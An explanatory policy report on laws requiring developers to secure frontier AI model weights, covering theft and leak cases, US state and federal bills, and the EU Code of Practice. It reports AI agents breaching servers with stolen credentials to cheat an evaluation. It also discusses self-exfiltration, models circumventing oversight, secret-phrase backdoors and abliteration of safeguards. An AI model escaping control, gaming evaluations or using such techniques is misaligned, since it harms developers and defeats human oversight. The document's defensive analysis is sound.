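# Legal duties to secure frontier AI model weights and prevent their unintended release

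## What model weights are and how they get out

Developers store a frontier AI model as a very large file of numbers. Anyone with a copy of the file and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's permission and without most of the safeguards the developer placed around it. Legislators in the United States and the European Union have begun to write rules on how developers must guard that file, and several developers had already made promises about this. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science with contributions from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. They described most risk management as still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to make some practices legal requirements.

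### The file

A language model converts text into numbers and passes them through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time, over a vast amount of text, until the results are useful. Whatever the model has learned is stored in the weights. The program that carries out the multiplications is tiny by comparison, and much of it follows published designs. Someone who has the weights and the code needs nothing more from the developer to run the model.

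The size of a weight file is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the space each one takes up. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about one terabyte at one byte each, or two terabytes at two bytes each, which is a common format. Engineers can also round the numbers more coarsely, which is called quantisation. At half a byte each, the file shrinks to about 500 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. Developers mostly do not disclose the parameter counts of their best models, so the trillion here is a round figure for illustration. Training a model of this size occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, but the resulting weights can be copied onto a portable drive.

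Running the model is harder than carrying it, because a computer must hold the whole file in the memory of its AI chips to answer at a useful speed. With 80 gigabytes on each chip, a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 chips, before counting any working memory. Most individuals cannot get that much hardware, but a company, a government, or a criminal group with a rented or hijacked cloud account easily can, so the hardware requirement limits who could exploit a stolen file but does little to protect it.

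Nobody can recall a copy of model weights once it gets out. The copy is identical to the original, works without any connection to the developer, and can be copied again. A court can order someone to delete the file, and a website can take it down, but neither step removes copies that nobody knows about. Recovering one copy doesn't show that no others exist. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice it.

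Most of a developer's safeguards do not come with a copy of the weights. Some, such as filters on questions and answers or the monitoring of accounts, are separate software on the developer's computers. Others come from training the model to refuse certain requests. Those are copied with the weights, but a person who can edit the weights can remove them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names one technique for removing them, "abliteration", and quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, who considers the safeguards on a downloadable model "effectively meaningless". He was talking about open-weight models, which their developers publish on purpose, but the same applies to a stolen model.

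### Using a model without holding it

Most people who use a frontier model have no access to its weights. They type into a web page, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API). The developer's computers run the model and send back only the answer, so the developer can keep records, refuse a request or close an account. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was able to ban and report users whose work could have supported biological weapons development, as CBS News noted, in part because they were using Anthropic's own system.

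Criminals routinely steal this kind of access, which security researchers call "LLMjacking". The thief takes a company's API key, the secret string that identifies a paying customer, and runs models at that company's expense or resells the access. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's security teams found fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day, and totals reaching $1 million at some organisations. According to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the security firm Wiz found that thieves tested one stolen key within 30 minutes, checked for a few days that it still worked, and then made about 800,000 calls to an Amazon model service in 30 hours. The calls stopped when the victim fixed the problem.

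Unreleased models can be exposed in the same way. In 2025, an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left a key in a public code repository. The key let anyone who found it query at least 60 private models, some apparently trained on SpaceX and Tesla data, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025). A firm that scans for leaked secrets warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April. The lapse was serious, but nothing in the account suggests that any weights were copied. xAI could end the exposure by cancelling the key, which would not have been enough if someone had copied the weights.

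The two kinds of loss partly overlap. A person who collects enough of a model's answers can train another model on them. This practice, known as distillation, copies abilities without copying weights. A stolen credential also sometimes gives access to more than the ability to query the model.

### Theft

Unreleased weights (those the developer has not published for download) can leave the developer's systems in three ways. An outsider or an insider can steal them. Someone can leak them, by mistake or by passing on a copy they held lawfully. The model itself can also copy them out. Security specialists call unauthorised copying of this kind exfiltration, whether a person or a model does it.

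The closest thing to a public case of weight theft in 2026 happened at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. Infobae reported that, in its first bulletin, the company described access to the settings of certain jobs in a limited number of accounts and said it had no evidence that anyone had reached models or training data. On 24 October an intruder got in through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines and ran an unauthorised workload there. On 9 November the company revised its account of the first breach. For a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the intruders had accessed "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, a report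 from Taiwan, took "incomplete models" to mean incomplete model weights.

The seriousness of this breach is hard to judge. Fireworks is a host, not a frontier developer, and the press accounts do not identify whose models the intruders reached. Part of its business is serving open-weight models, which anyone can download, though the theft of a customer's privately adapted version would be more serious. "Incomplete" could mean a half-trained model or part of a file. The episode does show fairly clearly that weights can be stored on machines two companies removed from their owner, and that a first announcement of "no evidence of access" can hold for only about a month.

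Beyond that, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of unreleased weights from a frontier developer, in 2026 or earlier. This is limited reassurance, because thefts could go undetected or undisclosed. A careful thief leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. A state that had obtained a rival's model would have strong reasons to keep quiet, and the victim may have commercial reasons not to disclose the theft.

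Developers' own statements suggest that their model weights are vulnerable to theft. In a risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and maintained that no leading developer had reached the required level. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), which relays that admission along with reporting by the Financial Times, adds that assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of five security levels devised by RAND, an American research institute. Anthropic also disclosed in the filing for its stock market listing that it had delayed the main training of a new frontier model for more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against the theft of weights and other intellectual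 property, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

Outside specialists worry most about states. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked what the field should do. They rated a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as most important. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for, or own part of, companies that sell AI security services, which is a reason to give the ranking somewhat less weight. But a deterrence strategy is a job for governments and not an obvious product for those companies to sell.

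### Leaks

The two best-known releases against a developer's wishes involved no break-in. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted the files or tools for downloading them, but the requests had little effect on copies already in circulation. Within weeks a programmer had published software that ran the smallest version on a laptop.

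In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral also leaked. An anonymous user uploaded the 70-billion-parameter model to Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, under the name "miqu". Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that it was a quantised version of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of a customer with early access. Mistral had marked the copy so it could recognise it, which helped establish where the file came from but did not help get it back.

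Neither model was state of the art when it leaked, and Meta went on to publish the next LLaMA models openly, so the harm from these two leaks was probably small. They are useful mainly as evidence of how weights get out. In both cases the developer had chosen to share the file and relied on a licence or a contract to stop it spreading further, so better security at the developer's own premises would not have helped. A duty limited to those premises does not cover the partners, customers and cloud companies that hold copies with permission.

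### A model that copies itself out

The remaining route does not require a human thief. An AI agent, a model that works through a task by issuing commands to computers, might obtain its own weights and send them to a machine outside the developer's control. If it then ran the copy there, it would have replicated itself. To do this, it would need access to where the weights are stored, a connection that could send out a terabyte without anyone noticing, and enough chips at the destination to run the copy.

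There is no public case of a frontier model exfiltrating its own weights, but some of the abilities it would need have appeared separately. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers, apparently to cheat on an evaluation. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the same agents breached OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets there. An agent can run commands on someone else's server without moving its weights, because the model producing the commands can keep running where it was. But a human thief trying to reach the weights would look for stored secrets too. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked research on attacks by AI systems on their own hosting infrastructure fifth among the most cost-effective things the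 field could do.

A model that copies out its own weights also poses a legal problem, because it is not a legal person and can be neither prosecuted nor sued. Criminal law can punish a person who steals weights, and a contract can bind a customer who receives them. When the model itself copies them out, any liability has to fall on a company or a human being, and the developer is the obvious candidate.

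### Three forms of legal duty

Developers already have reasons to guard their weights, which are among their most valuable assets. The case for a legal duty is that those reasons are not strong enough. A company whose weights are stolen loses a trade secret, but the harm from an attack carried out with the stolen model falls largely on other people. Protection can also put a developer at a competitive disadvantage. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official cited by The Free Press Journal, listed isolating systems from outside networks and restricting employees' access, measures that could slow the development of new models. One objection to a legal duty is that the public loses little if a stolen model is barely better than the open-weight models already available. This objection is fair for some models, and its strength depends on how wide the gap is at the time.

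Older law does not oblige developers to secure model weights for other people's protection. Trade secret law gives them only an incentive to do so. It lets an owner sue a thief, but in the United States it protects only information that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret.

A new duty can take one of three forms, and an example helps to tell them apart. Suppose a developer announces that only 50 employees have access to its weights when 300 actually do, and one of the 300 sells a copy to a criminal group.

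Under a duty to disclose, the developer must publish or report what it does to protect its weights. The company in the example violated this duty by announcing a false number. If it had announced 300, it would have complied, and the sale of the copy alone would not have violated the duty. Such a duty is easy to write because legislators don't have to know what good security looks like, and it lets outsiders compare companies and press the worst of them to improve. But a company can comply by accurately describing poor security. Rules that require a developer to report a breach are also duties to disclose.

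A duty to reach a stated level of protection applies whether or not anything has gone wrong. If the level allowed access to no more than 50 people, the developer was in breach from the day the 51st gained access, and a regulator could have acted before the sale. What the duty requires depends on how the legislator states the level. The legislator can set a concrete requirement, such as a cap on access or the ability to withstand a certain class of attacker, or use a word like "adequate" or "reasonable" and leave a regulator or a court to decide later what it required.

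A liability rule makes the developer pay when somebody is harmed with its model. Nobody has to define good security in advance, and a company that expects to pay has a reason to find the cheapest effective precautions. But a victim of a criminal group would have to show that the group used this developer's model and, unless liability is strict, that the developer was careless. A court might also treat the criminals' own act as the real cause, and the damage could exceed what the company can pay.

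There is a good argument for the second form, because a leaked copy cannot be recalled and this is the only one of the three that requires protection before a leak. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more". It is difficult to decide how much protection to require. According to Anthropic, no leading developer now has protection against the most capable states, so a law could not demand that today without asking for more than any of them has.

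## What American state laws and the federal bill require

American legislators have so far avoided deciding how much protection to require for model weights. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a frontier AI law, and all three address weight theft in almost the same words. They require a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework that covers, among other things, how it secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

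California's law, SB 53, came first. The governor approved it on 29 September 2025, according to Plural Policy's bill history, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill, which the governor signed in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended act closely follows California's and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, whose start date is less settled. In the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, the framework duty begins on 1 January 2028. Later amendments could change that date, and the act itself could take effect well before the duty begins.

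### Who must comply

The three laws define a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications). One widely used AI chip performs perhaps 400 trillion operations a second in practice, so a training run of that size would take 30,000 of them a little over three months. California's definitions, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, count the computing used for the original run and for any later fine-tuning or other material modification. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts such a run, even if it never finishes.

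The framework duty in SB 53 falls only on "large" frontier developers. These are developers whose gross revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). A federal draft with the same threshold would cover firms including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

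Revenue is an odd test because it has little to do with how dangerous a stolen model would be. A start-up that has raised several billion dollars but has no revenue yet could train a frontier model without having to publish anything about how it secures the weights. The threshold presumably exists to spare small companies the paperwork, but a company that can pay to train a model with 10^26 operations can probably also pay for a security plan.

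Companies that store weights they did not train also fall outside the duty. Fireworks AI, the host that intruders breached in October 2026, would not become a frontier developer by storing its customers' models. A customer that passes on a copy, as happened with Mistral's model, is an "external party", so the developer's framework should address that risk, but the customer has no duty of its own under these laws.

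### What the words cover

The statute defines a "model weight" as a single trained number in a frontier model. This definition excludes training code and research notes, which might help a rival almost as much. Because each number is a weight, the definition presumably also covers part of a file, which would matter in a case like the "incomplete models" at Fireworks.

California's law defines "deploy" but not "unreleased". The more sensible reading is that weights stay unreleased until the developer publishes them for download. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, so a developer deploys a chatbot on the day it opens to the public. If "released" meant the same as "deployed", the clause would stop protecting the model's weights that day, even though they would be as valuable as ever.

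"Modification" means tampering. Someone with write access to the weights file could, without stealing the weights, retrain the model slightly so that it misbehaves when a prompt contains a secret phrase.

"Transfer" fits copying the file to a drive or sending it to another server, but not using the model where it is. A thief who finds an API key, as in the xAI case, transfers no weights, and neither does a competitor who trains a model on another model's answers. The same statutes define reportable incidents to include unauthorised "access" as well as exfiltration, which makes it more likely that "transfer" was meant to be narrower.

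Because the wording includes "internal" parties, a framework must cover the developer's own employees and contractors as well as hackers. It probably does not cover a model that copies itself out of the developer's systems, because in legal usage a party is normally a person or an organisation. The framework must still address that possibility under a separate item, found in both the California and Illinois laws, on risks from a developer's internal use of its models. That item expressly includes a model that circumvents oversight.

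### A duty to keep one's own promises

According to an analysis by the California Legislature, SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, and comply with" a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" a list of subjects. The developer must follow whatever it writes, but the requirement to describe its approach sets no minimum standard.

The company in the earlier example announces that 50 employees have access to its weights when 300 do. If its framework sets the limit at 50, the company has broken the law twice, by making a false statement and by failing to follow its own framework. Both breaches happened before anyone sold a copy of the weights. If the framework instead limited access to staff "with a business need", giving access to 300 people, or even 3,000, might well be lawful.

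These laws create a duty to protect weights, but each developer chooses how much protection it owes. This gives developers a reason to be vague, because a court can find that a precise promise was broken. Public comparison might encourage precision, since customers and journalists can compare developers' frameworks. However, the Illinois text allows a developer to redact whatever it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Much of what a framework contains about weight security will qualify, often legitimately, because a published list of defences would help an attacker.

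A developer is also free to weaken its own framework. It must review the framework at least once a year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). Under the Illinois text, a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company about to breach its framework could therefore rewrite it, but would have to explain publicly why it now promises less.

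An outside standard might enter in one way, through the requirement that the framework describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. If an accepted standard for weight security emerges, a large developer that ignores it will be expected to explain why, but ignoring it would not in itself break the law.

A ban on false statements reinforces these rules. The Illinois text prohibits any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not misstate their compliance with their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. California has a matching ban. Together, the rules can reach a developer that lies about its security or neglects security it promised to maintain,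 but not one that is careless and honest about it.

### Independent audits in Illinois

Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with the framework section of the act. Under the engrossed text, this duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result.

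The auditor sees everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Because this means one more outsider knows how the developer guards its weights, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and take no copies away. The auditor's report must cover whether the developer has substantially complied, any material deviations, and an assessment of the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

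The audit addresses a weakness in the other two laws. Without it, a state would usually learn from a whistleblower, or after a theft, that a company had ignored its framework. But the auditor measures the developer against the developer's own framework, so a company that promised little can get a clean report without doing much. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do in financial auditing, where auditors have a mixed record of catching misconduct by large clients.

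### What earlier bills would have required

California and New York both came close to imposing a direct duty to secure weights. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. Before training began, the developer would have had to adopt reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. These would have had to suit the model's risks, including attacks by "advanced persistent threats", meaning patient, well-funded intruders who often work for a state. The bill also contained a shutdown duty.

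New York's original RAISE bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025, was similar. It would have required a large developer to implement appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and barred it from deploying a model that posed such a risk. The developer's written protocol would have had to describe reasonable cybersecurity protections, again taking sophisticated attackers into account. The bill also covered some models distilled from frontier models. The later laws use a single computing threshold, so they don't cover a distilled model trained with fewer operations than that.

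SB 53 and SB 1047 would treat the same theft differently. Suppose hackers working for a foreign government copy the weights of a developer whose security was weak but honestly described in its framework. Under SB 53, the state would have to identify a promise the developer broke. Under SB 1047, it could have argued that the protections were unreasonable given who was likely to attack. The developer would have replied that nobody in the industry could have stopped those attackers, and Anthropic's admission about the industry's defences suggests that this reply would have carried weight. Courts would have needed several years, and probably several theft cases, to work out what "reasonable" meant.

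Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected mainly that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, when smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. That is a fair criticism of the bill's scope, but hardly an argument against securing weights. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations.

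Even the milder approach has met resistance. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a state House committee without dissent. It died in the state Senate after the White House wrote in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill.

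### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft released on 4 June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. They later split up the draft, and its rules for the most powerful models were introduced as a separate bill on 23 July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

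The sponsors' July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, borrows heavily from state laws. It would require a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". "Nonpublic" is clearer than "unreleased", because a model behind an API is plainly not public in this sense. The clause also omits the words "by internal or external parties", which avoids the question of whether a model that copies itself is a party.

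The bill has three tiers, and the financial tests look back over 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | What it must do about weights |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report incidents, including the theft of weights |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a framework that covers weight security; hire an auditor every year |
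| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is adequate |

These tests improve on the states' threshold of $500 million in annual sales because they also count spending, so a laboratory that spends heavily is covered even if its sales are modest. A laboratory with no sales would still be exempt. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation, including the computing threshold, but could not lower them. The ban on lowering them looks like a mistake if better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computing.

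The federal bill differs most from state law in requiring a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to set minimum requirements for frameworks. The Under Secretary would have to issue these regulations within 180 days of enactment, cover every subject on the list, and review them each year. If the regulations required developers to commit in their frameworks to withstanding a given class of attacker, US law would impose a real duty to protect weights. But "minimum requirements" for a document could also mean just a list of headings it must include. The bill leaves that choice to the Under Secretary, so the strength of the duty would depend on who held the post.

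For large developers, the bill copies the Illinois audit almost word for word, and the auditor checks only whether the company follows its own framework. For very large developers, a licensed verifier judges whether the framework and the practice behind it achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", so a company could follow its framework and still fail. The bill defines acceptable levels as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

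The definition is awkward to apply to weights. The verifier would have to estimate how likely a theft is and how much damage the thieves would do, and weigh that against the benefits of a commercial product. Taken literally, the definition could allow a very useful model to pass with poor security.

At least every six months, the verifier would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company would have 14 days to explain what it is doing about any recommendations, and the verifier would have seven more days to give an opinion on whether this is enough. The July text does not expressly require the company to carry out the recommendations, but the department's rules would have to specify when corrective action is mandatory. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

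The bill's prohibition on false statements is weaker than those in the state laws. It covers only the reports that accompany new models, and only statements that the developer knows to be inaccurate, so it would not cover a careless misstatement in the framework itself. The bill's redaction rule is stricter. A developer that redacts part of a published document must send the full version to the Under Secretary, whereas Illinois only requires the developer to keep the full version for five years. The bill's rule would let one regulator compare the unredacted security plans of all the leading developers, but it would also make that regulator's office an attractive target for foreign intelligence services.

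### What would happen to the state laws

Section 9 of the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of how they manage catastrophic risk, third-party audits, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws and their rules on how people use AI, protecting minors, and their own purchases. According to Hendrix, the broader June draft covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of models but would have expired after three years. The July text has no expiry date.

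Trahan's office expected the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois to be "federalized", according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The bill's wording makes this less certain. The duty to publish a framework is clearly disclosure, and the Illinois audits are clearly audits, but the duty to *comply with* a framework is harder to place in any of the three fields. It is also not obvious that the word "new" covers laws already on the books.

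A direct duty to secure weights, like the one in SB 1047, would not require disclosure, an audit or a report, so the plain words of section 9 might still allow a state to impose one. That would be a strange result for a bill meant to give developers a single set of rules, and a court might well read the section more broadly to avoid it.

The state laws stand until Congress passes a law overriding them. The administration has tried other means of overriding them, including a December 2025 executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has opposed each attempt. Its director, Alan Butler, argues that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).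 He is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a court could still strike one down on other grounds.

### After the November elections

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the bill in November and a floor vote in December. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the 3 November elections. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a new version with what she calls "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but keep those that are more protective. She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

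As of early December 2026, H.R. 9925's two authors no longer agree on one of its main provisions. The bill lapses when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, and passage looks very unlikely. A successor would start with friendlier majorities but could still be blocked. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at 259 seats or more in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber. President Trump's White House has called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, so Trahan's version would need Republican votes in any case.

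### For and against a single national rule

The industry's case for overriding state AI laws is mostly about cost. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), wants one standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. In a debate on 1 December, he argued that inconsistent requirements hurt smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The CCIA estimates that overriding these laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, based on its own assumptions about how fast firms would adopt AI. Erin Houchin, a Republican who backed the June draft, warned of "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws" (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*).

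These arguments are stronger for AI law in general than for weight security. The duty to publish a framework applies to a few very rich companies, and so far three states require the same thing in the same words, so one document can satisfy them all. If the states diverged, a developer could usually follow the strictest rule, because it has one set of weights to guard. The rules would conflict only if two states demanded incompatible measures.

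A better reason for a national rule is that the most dangerous thieves are foreign governments, and federal agencies know far more than a state attorney general about what those governments can do. Even Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill and opposes broad pre-emption, would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The theft of a frontier model is a very clear example of such a risk. California accepted a version of this reasoning in SB 53, which overrides later city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

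The opponents' strongest argument is that Congress might override state laws with a weak federal one and then not revisit it. Fiefia was one of 203 state lawmakers who signed a letter in June against the draft's three-year freeze, and he said at the December debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called state lawmakers a "backstop" while Congress has stalled. Every binding American rule on frontier weight security so far has come from a state, which supports the opponents' case.

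Trahan's floor addresses much of that objection and resembles Butler's call at the debate for Congress to match the strongest state protections. But it would leave some of the variation the industry complains about. Somebody would also have to decide which state laws count as "more protective", which is not always obvious with weights. For example, a state might require developers to publish more detail about their defences, which would help outsiders hold a company to its word but might also help a thief.

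## What European Union law requires

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence from 2024, already imposes a duty much like the one in the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. It requires the companies behind the most capable models to protect them, whether or not they have promised to. Article 55(1)(d), which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

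The article does not define "adequate" or mention weights. Recital 115, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, extends the protection, "if appropriate", over the model's entire lifecycle (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115*). It also lists theft, accidental leaks and unauthorised releases among the dangers, and weights, algorithms and datasets among the things worth securing. California's clause is narrower because it leaves out training code. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but the EU's courts use them to interpret the articles.

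### Who must comply

The duty falls on the provider of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. Its provider is the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market, wherever that company is based. The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that standard shifts whenever a better model appears, Article 51 adds a fixed threshold. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

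The EU threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the 30,000 chips in the earlier example would exceed it in under ten days. The EU has no revenue test, so the duty also applies to start-ups that have sold nothing.

The presumption only determines who bears the burden of proof. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the duties apply, although the provider can request a reassessment later. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model to be as capable as those above it. A model distilled from a frontier model could come under the duty in this way. The American state laws do not provide for such designation. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction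 to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* estimated that 5 to 15 companies worldwide were above the threshold. That number will probably grow as computing gets cheaper.

A company that only hosts other people's models, as Fireworks AI does, is not their provider. But the provider's duty extends to "the physical infrastructure of the model", which plausibly includes rented machines. If so, a developer that stores its weights with a host is still responsible for protecting them.

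### The attackers a developer must plan for

The Act lets providers rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the present Code, dated 10 July 2025, is adequate for this purpose, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) contains ten commitments, and the sixth covers security.

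Under Commitment 6, a company that signs the Code must protect its models well enough that the remaining risk from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release is "acceptable". The company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and justifies them in a framework that it sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. This part of the commitment is close to the American approach, but the Code also requires the company to plan for certain attackers and put a list of protections in place.

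The company must write down a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences should withstand, including at least "non-state external threats" and "insider threats". Non-state external threats are groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have substantial tools for attacking computer systems, but no access to the target. This description closely follows the attacker in the third of RAND's five security levels. Insider threats include managers, disgruntled employees, infiltrators and AI models, for example a model that exfiltrates itself. They also include accidental leaks. The American phrase "internal or external parties" leaves it unclear whether AI models and accidental leaks are covered.

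The company must also name any "other expected threat actors", taking into account how capable its models are and will soon be. The Code does not mention governments here, but the developer of a leading model would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect foreign intelligence services to be among them. If it names them, it commits itself to a level of protection that, according to Anthropic, no leading developer has reached. Developers therefore have a reason to leave out the most dangerous attackers, and the AI Office is responsible for objecting if they do.

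A framework template from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, called for at least RAND's third security level, with stronger security for riskier models. The final Code instead describes the attackers in its own words and mentions RAND's report only as guidance that a company may compare itself with. The two descriptions match closely, so the change probably matters little for the minimum, but it leaves the Code without a ready-made higher level for more dangerous models.

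### The list of protections

An annex to the Code lists 25 objectives, each with a recommended method. Developers must meet the objectives but may use a different method if it achieves the same thing. For example, they must prevent unauthorised access to weights in storage and transit. The recommended method is at least 256-bit encryption, with the keys kept in a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module, but a developer could justify keeping them in other tamper-resistant hardware.

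The list includes ordinary office security measures, such as multi-factor login, email filtering, rules for portable drives and prompt software updates. These measures belong there because an intruder who wants the weights may well start with an employee's laptop.

The rules on storage are more specific. The developer must keep an internal register of every device and location that holds a copy of the weights, and must receive an alert if anyone copies them to a device it does not manage. It may decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. It should also, "as appropriate", use confidential computing, which protects the weights inside the chip while the model runs. Only people who need to enter the data centre may do so, and the developer must inspect the site for unauthorised people and devices. After a breach like the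 one at Fireworks, the register would at least let the model's owner see which hosts had a copy.

Other rules cover interfaces, which are any software that can reach the weights, such as the program that answers customers' requests. A security team must review this software, or automated tools must check it to the standard the developer uses for its other sensitive code. The developer must authorise each person and program individually and check the authorisations at least every six months. It must also harden the interfaces, for instance by limiting how fast they can send out data, and limit the number of people who can bypass those controls.

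Under the Code, the company in the earlier example would have to show that each of the 300 employees with access to its weights needed that access. The Code sets no maximum, so 300 might be acceptable, but a vaguely stated "business need" would not be enough to justify giving someone access.

The developer must guard against insiders by running background checks on anyone who has or might reasonably get access to the weights, including contractors, and by training staff to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. It must run models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) to make it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere. It must also check training data for signs of tampering.

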